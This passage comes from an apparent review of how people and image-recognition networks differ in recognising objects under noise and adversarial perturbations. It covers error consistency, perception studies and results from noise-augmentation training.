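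| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy as people, so its κ with them could have been as high as about 0.95. The actual value, 0.315, is well above chance, so people and this network find many of the same silhouettes hard. It is also clearly lower than the average κ between two people, so unequal accuracy can't be the whole reason that networks make different errors from people.

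Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those, all commercial systems, were also as consistent with people as people were with one another. Newer versions weren't always closer to people, as the two Claude models show.

These values are very uncertain because there were only 80 pictures, and Claude Opus 4.6's range includes the human average. Individual people also varied a lot, with κ between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. The best match between one person and the rest of the group was 0.616, so Claude Opus 4.6 was about as typical as the most typical people. Noise disturbs texture and fine detail most, and silhouettes have neither, so a model could do well on silhouettes and still fail on different noisy photographs than people do.

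### Images that mislead both

Researchers have also looked for overlap by showing people images designed to fool networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations that misled several networks at once. They added a step that imitates how the eye blurs whatever is away from the centre of gaze, to make the perturbations more likely to affect people.

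Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. A perturbation towards the wrong class made them choose that class more often. The same perturbation turned upside down had less effect, so the errors weren't only due to the picture being harder to see. When the picture showed neither class, people still tended to choose the one the perturbation favoured.

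These results suggest that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, at least at first glance. But the effect was much smaller on people than on networks. People also saw the images so briefly that they had little time to correct a first impression, so someone who can study a picture for several seconds might not make the same mistake.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which people had more time and a different task, guessing a computer's labels for deceptive pictures. Many of the pictures looked like abstract patterns or static, yet most participants guessed better than chance.

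One reply is that people can guess a machine's answer without seeing the object themselves. They might expect a computer to call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus because school buses are yellow and black. The answer options also matter, because if they are "school bus" and "violin", the stripes only have to look more like a bus than a violin.

The guesses show that people can often find some resemblance behind a machine's error, which would be impossible if its labels were arbitrary. But a person who correctly guesses that a network will call a noisy car a frog may still see a car. To find out what people see, an experimenter would have to ask one group to name the object and another to guess the network's answer, using the same noisy pictures and list of classes. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Zhou and Firestone used ordinary photographs with random noise, so this comparison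 would provide new evidence about cases like the noisy car.

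## Does training on noisy images close the gap?

Few of the networks described so far had trained on noisy photographs. When researchers add one kind of noise to the training images, a network can become more accurate than people on that kind, but studies differ on how much this helps with other kinds.

### How a network learns from noise

Training on noisy images is called noise augmentation. The program adds new random noise to a photograph each time it is used in training. The network computes class probabilities for the noisy image, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the clean photograph's reference label. Because the noise is different every time, memorising it doesn't help, and the network has to learn features that still separate the classes when noise is present.

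The patch comparison from the first section shows how this changes what a rule learns. Suppose a rule computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values, and the sum should equal y, which is 1 if the left patch is brighter and −1 if the right one is. With the squared error as the penalty, and ignoring clipping, the average over many draws of noise is

average of (y − w·(x + n))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖².

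The first term is the penalty on the clean picture. The second comes from the noise and grows with the size of the weights.

If the patches differ by 0.06, a rule that compares two single pixels needs weights of about ±16.7 to produce a sum of 1. At σ = 0.05, noise adds 1.39 to this rule's penalty. A rule that compares the averages of 64 pixels from each patch spreads the same total weight over all of them, so noise adds only 0.02. Training on noisy images therefore strongly favours averaging, whereas training on clean images gives no reason to prefer either rule, because both are perfect on clean patches.

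In a full network, training on noise can also adjust the later layers to the shifted responses that rectification produces. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics only partly corrects these shifts.

Keeping the reference label makes sense only if the noisy image still contains some trace of the object. Otherwise, training penalises the network for failing to guess the label.

### Above 80% on one noise, near chance on another

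Dodge and Karam found that extra training on distorted pictures helped networks but didn't bring them up to human accuracy. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, the Tübingen group instead trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures. They used a 50-layer residual network with sixteen outputs, one for each category in their human experiments. For training, they used the ImageNet photographs that fit those categories, about a fifth of the whole set.

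The researchers trained nine such networks, each on a single kind of picture. They trained one on pictures with uniform noise, at widths drawn from the eight used in the human test, and another on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They reduced the contrast to 30% before adding either noise. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| | Uniform noise, width 0.35 | Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels |
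|---|---|---|
| People | 45.6% | not tested |
| Network trained on uniform noise | over 80% | under 8% |
| Network trained on salt-and-pepper noise | under 11% | over 79% |

Each network did very well on the noise it was trained on and little or no better than chance on the other. Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained two more networks on every distortion except one, leaving out uniform noise for the first and salt-and-pepper noise for the second. Both networks reached at least 70% accuracy on every distortion they were trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the one left out.

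The comparison with people favours the networks. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) point out in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that the Tübingen networks were trained and tested on the same photographs. This makes the failures more striking, because the networks couldn't recognise familiar photographs under unfamiliar noise. The claim that people would find the two noises about equally hard is less well supported, since it rests on informal comparisons.

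The failures also show that the networks hadn't simply learned to average neighbouring pixels. Uniform noise with a width of 0.35 (σ ≈ 0.20) changes pixel values about as much as turning 20% of mid-grey pixels black or white (σ ≈ 0.22), and averaging would reduce both by the same factor. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves four out of five pixels untouched, so a network can learn to ignore the extreme values and use the rest. That doesn't work against uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The network trained on uniform noise must also have learned something specific to that noise, though it's less obvious what.

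### Different noise is hard for people and networks

Jang, McCormack and Tong compared 20 people with eight pretrained networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They used 800 greyscale ImageNet photographs from sixteen categories, among them sports cars and jeeps, and none of the networks had trained on these photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Instead of adding noise to the full photograph, the researchers blended the two:

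noisy picture = share × photograph + (1 − share) × noise.

One kind of noise was white, and the other was correlated between neighbouring pixels and looked like clouds. The researchers made the second kind by averaging the strength of the photographs' waves at each frequency and shifting the waves by random amounts. The table gives the share of the photograph that observers needed to get half the answers right, so lower is better.

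| | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Pretrained networks | 53.5% | 44.6% |

People tolerated much more noise of both kinds than the networks did. At full contrast, the threshold for white noise corresponds to σ ≈ 0.49 for people and σ ≈ 0.14 for the networks. This ratio of more than three is at the lower end of what the Tübingen group had found.

Correlated noise was harder for people, while white noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. Since averaging removes much more white noise than correlated noise, Jang and colleagues conclude that standard networks fail to combine information over large enough areas. The researchers didn't match the two noises in strength, so the size of the difference within either row means little. But people and networks saw the same noises, so a mismatch in strength can't explain why one noise was harder for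 people and the other was harder for most networks.

As in earlier experiments, the networks also favoured a few answers. In white noise these were "hare", "cat" and "couch", while people's errors were spread fairly evenly over the categories.

### Training one network on both noises

Jang and colleagues then further trained a pretrained VGG-19 on noisy pictures from the sixteen categories. When they used a single strength of noise, the network improved on noisy pictures but became clearly worse on clean ones. Mixing clean and noisy pictures avoided most of this loss. Training worked best when the photograph's share of the noisy picture was 20%. At 10%, the task became too hard and learning suffered.

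Their final network was trained on clean images and on images with both kinds of noise at a range of strengths. It tolerated more of each kind than any of the 20 people, and correlated noise now impaired it more than white noise, as it does people.

This reversal doesn't require human-like processing. Correlated noise is harder than white noise for any observer to separate from the photographs, because its power is at the same frequencies as theirs. A network that has learned to remove white noise should therefore end up with the same order of difficulty as people.

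A more demanding test is whether the photographs that are hard for people are also hard for the network. Another 20 people watched each of the 800 photographs emerge from white noise, with the photograph's share of the image rising by 2.5 percentage points every 0.4 seconds. They stopped the display when they thought they knew the object, and earned more for correct answers given earlier. The researchers measured each network's threshold for the same photographs using 50 different noise patterns at each noise level.

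| Compared with people's thresholds | Correlation |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 with extra training on clean pictures | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 with noise training | 0.53 |
| One half of the people with the other half | 0.94 |

Both networks had the same amount of extra training, so the improvement must come from the noise. The first network accounts for about 6% of the variation in human thresholds and the second for about 28% (the squares of their correlations). Most of the differences between easy and hard photographs remain unexplained, although people agree closely about them. The figure of 0.94 compares averages over ten people, so two individuals would agree less.

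The participants also marked the parts of each picture that they had used. In nearly clean pictures, both networks relied on much the same parts as people, but in heavy noise only the noise-trained network did.

### Brain responses to noisy pictures

Jang and colleagues also scanned the brains of eight people while they looked at sixteen photographs, each shown clean, in white noise and in correlated noise. For every pair of the 48 pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the brain responses were. They did the same for each layer of the networks and compared the results. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard one.

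The brain results agreed with the behavioural ones. In the early visual areas, a program could identify objects from brain activity best without noise, less well in white noise and worst in correlated noise. In higher areas that respond to objects, white noise made no significant difference.

Two thirds of the pictures were noisy, though, and noise that strong badly disrupts a standard network's responses. Almost any network that could still recognise the objects might have matched the brain better. The result rules out the standard network as a good model of how people see noisy objects, but it is weaker evidence that the trained network works the way the brain does.

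Jang and colleagues suggest that people also learn to see through noise. They cite research in which children became much better at recognising objects in pixelated noise between the ages of three and five, and adults became much better at telling noisy faces apart with practice. This supports the objection that experience accounts for part of people's lead over networks trained only on clean pictures.

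### Which layers change

To find out where the network becomes resistant to noise, the researchers compared each layer's responses to a clean photograph with its responses to noisy versions. They recorded how much of the noisy image had to come from the photograph for the two sets of responses to correlate at 0.5. A low value means the layer is resistant to noise.

In the standard VGG-19, this value rose by an average of 0.008 per layer for white noise, so the disturbance grew through the network, as we would expect if each layer passes on a shift and adds to it. In the noise-trained network, the value fell by 0.017 per layer, so successive layers removed some of the noise. For correlated noise, it fell by only 0.002 per layer.

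The two networks were about equally sensitive in their first few layers. Noise training hardly changed the weights of the first layer but did change those of layers 2 to 17. So this network learned to cancel noise by combining the responses of largely unchanged early filters, not by blurring the picture at the start.

The early filters might have changed more if the network had started from random weights. When a network already has working filters, it may be easier to adjust the layers after them.

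### When the benefit carries over

The Tübingen result suggests that training on one type of noise helps a network only with that type. Jang and colleagues found partly the same pattern, since training on white noise alone didn't help with correlated noise, or vice versa. But their network trained on white Gaussian noise also performed well on salt-and-pepper noise, which the Tübingen network trained on uniform noise couldn't handle at all.

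They also trained a VGG-19 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using clean pictures and both types of noise, and tested it on 102 photographs of vehicles in real bad weather, such as rain, snow or fog. It recognised more of them than the standard network did, and the two networks did equally well on 102 photographs taken in clear conditions. The advantage was significant only for the photographs that people had rated as moderately or very noisy.

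The best evidence that the benefit carries over comes from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise in half of each batch. They tuned the noise level and found that a value near σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale worked best. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C. The noise column is calculated from their reported averages with and without the noise corruptions.

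| Training | Clean | Three kinds of noise | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | about 27% | 42.3% |
| Noise at σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | about 59% | 47.1% |
| Noise at five levels, 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | about 65% | 45.2% |

Noise training also improved accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions, with almost no loss on clean photographs. But this gain was under 5 percentage points, about a seventh of the gain on noise. The third network was trained on exactly the levels of Gaussian noise used in the benchmark. It did best on noise but gained less on the other corruptions, so there was still a trade-off between specialised and general performance.

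Training a network on images with Gaussian noise helped it equally against uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to make a network mislabel a typical photograph. The training raised that amount from σ ≈ 0.10 to σ ≈ 0.19 for both kinds of noise.

They also trained a second network to generate the most harmful random noise it could, still drawing a separate value for each pixel. This noise fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 at σ ≈ 0.04. So equally strong noises can differ greatly in the damage they do, depending on how their values are distributed, which may partly explain why the Tübingen networks failed. When Rusak and colleagues trained the classifier against this changing noise, its tolerance for Gaussian noise rose to σ ≈ 0.35, and its accuracy on clean photographs was still 76.0%.

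### Why the studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that the Tübingen group used much stronger noise. After adjusting for the reduced contrast, the three strongest of the eight noise levels correspond to σ ≈ 0.67 or more in an ordinary photograph. The tests in the table above also used strong noise, and this could hide a small benefit.

Noise strength can't be the whole explanation, however. The network that Jang and colleagues tested on salt-and-pepper noise had been trained on images in which the photograph's share was 20%, which also corresponds to σ ≈ 0.67.

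A second difference is that Rusak's and Jang's groups mixed clean pictures into the training. The Tübingen group also trained a network on equal parts ordinary colour photographs and pictures with uniform noise, and it still performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. But its noisy pictures were all grey and low in contrast, while its clean ones were in colour, so it could have learned a separate rule for each. In the other two studies, the clean and noisy pictures were much more alike, apart from the noise itself.

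The network's starting point may matter most. Rusak's and Jang's groups both began with networks that already recognised clean photographs, so training could adjust features that were useful for many kinds of picture. A network that starts from random weights and sees mostly one kind of noise can build its features around that noise. According to Rusak and colleagues, Ford and colleagues also trained from scratch and found only a small improvement on other kinds of corruption. But Ford's group added noise to every picture and used a different network design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point either. Training the same network on the same pictures from both starting points would isolate it.

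Some of the benefit may not require training on noise. Jeon, Parde and Tong cite work from 2024 in which additional training on blurry pictures made networks more like people. Human vision differs from that of standard networks in its resistance to noise and its use of shape. If training on blur helps with noise, the reason may be that networks learn to combine information over larger areas, which they can learn from many kinds of degraded picture.

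### How much noise does a CIFAR-10 network need?

In the newest experiment, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the same dataset as the noisy car. They added Gaussian noise to between 0% and 100% of the photographs, with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, presumably on the 0-to-1 scale, and trained ten networks for each setting.

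Adding noise to 5% of the training photographs, or 2,250 pictures, greatly improved accuracy on noisy test photographs. Raising the share above about 10% added little. On test photographs with salt-and-pepper noise in 20% of the pixels, a network trained only on clean photographs scored about 25%, while networks trained with noise in 10% to 20% of their pictures scored about 91%.

An improvement from only 5% noisy pictures suggests that the network already had most of the features it needed. Mummadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they retrained only the normalisation layers of a network. Updated normalisation statistics are unlikely to explain much of the improvement here, because so few noisy pictures would barely change the averages.

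Training with even the strongest salt-and-pepper noise lowered accuracy on clean photographs only from about 92% to 91%. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 also did little harm, but at 0.3 and 0.5 clean accuracy fell as the share of noisy training pictures grew. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues recommend the two lower levels as the best compromise.

The study tested each network only on the kind and strength of noise it had trained on, and didn't test people. It therefore shows how easily a CIFAR-10 network can learn to handle a known noise, which is the easier part of the problem. The Tübingen networks had also learned to do this.

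Filtering out fine detail lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs by more than five points, but Rusak and colleagues' well-tuned noise training lowered it by only 0.2 points for the same design. The noise-trained network must still be using fine detail when the picture is clean enough for that detail to be reliable.
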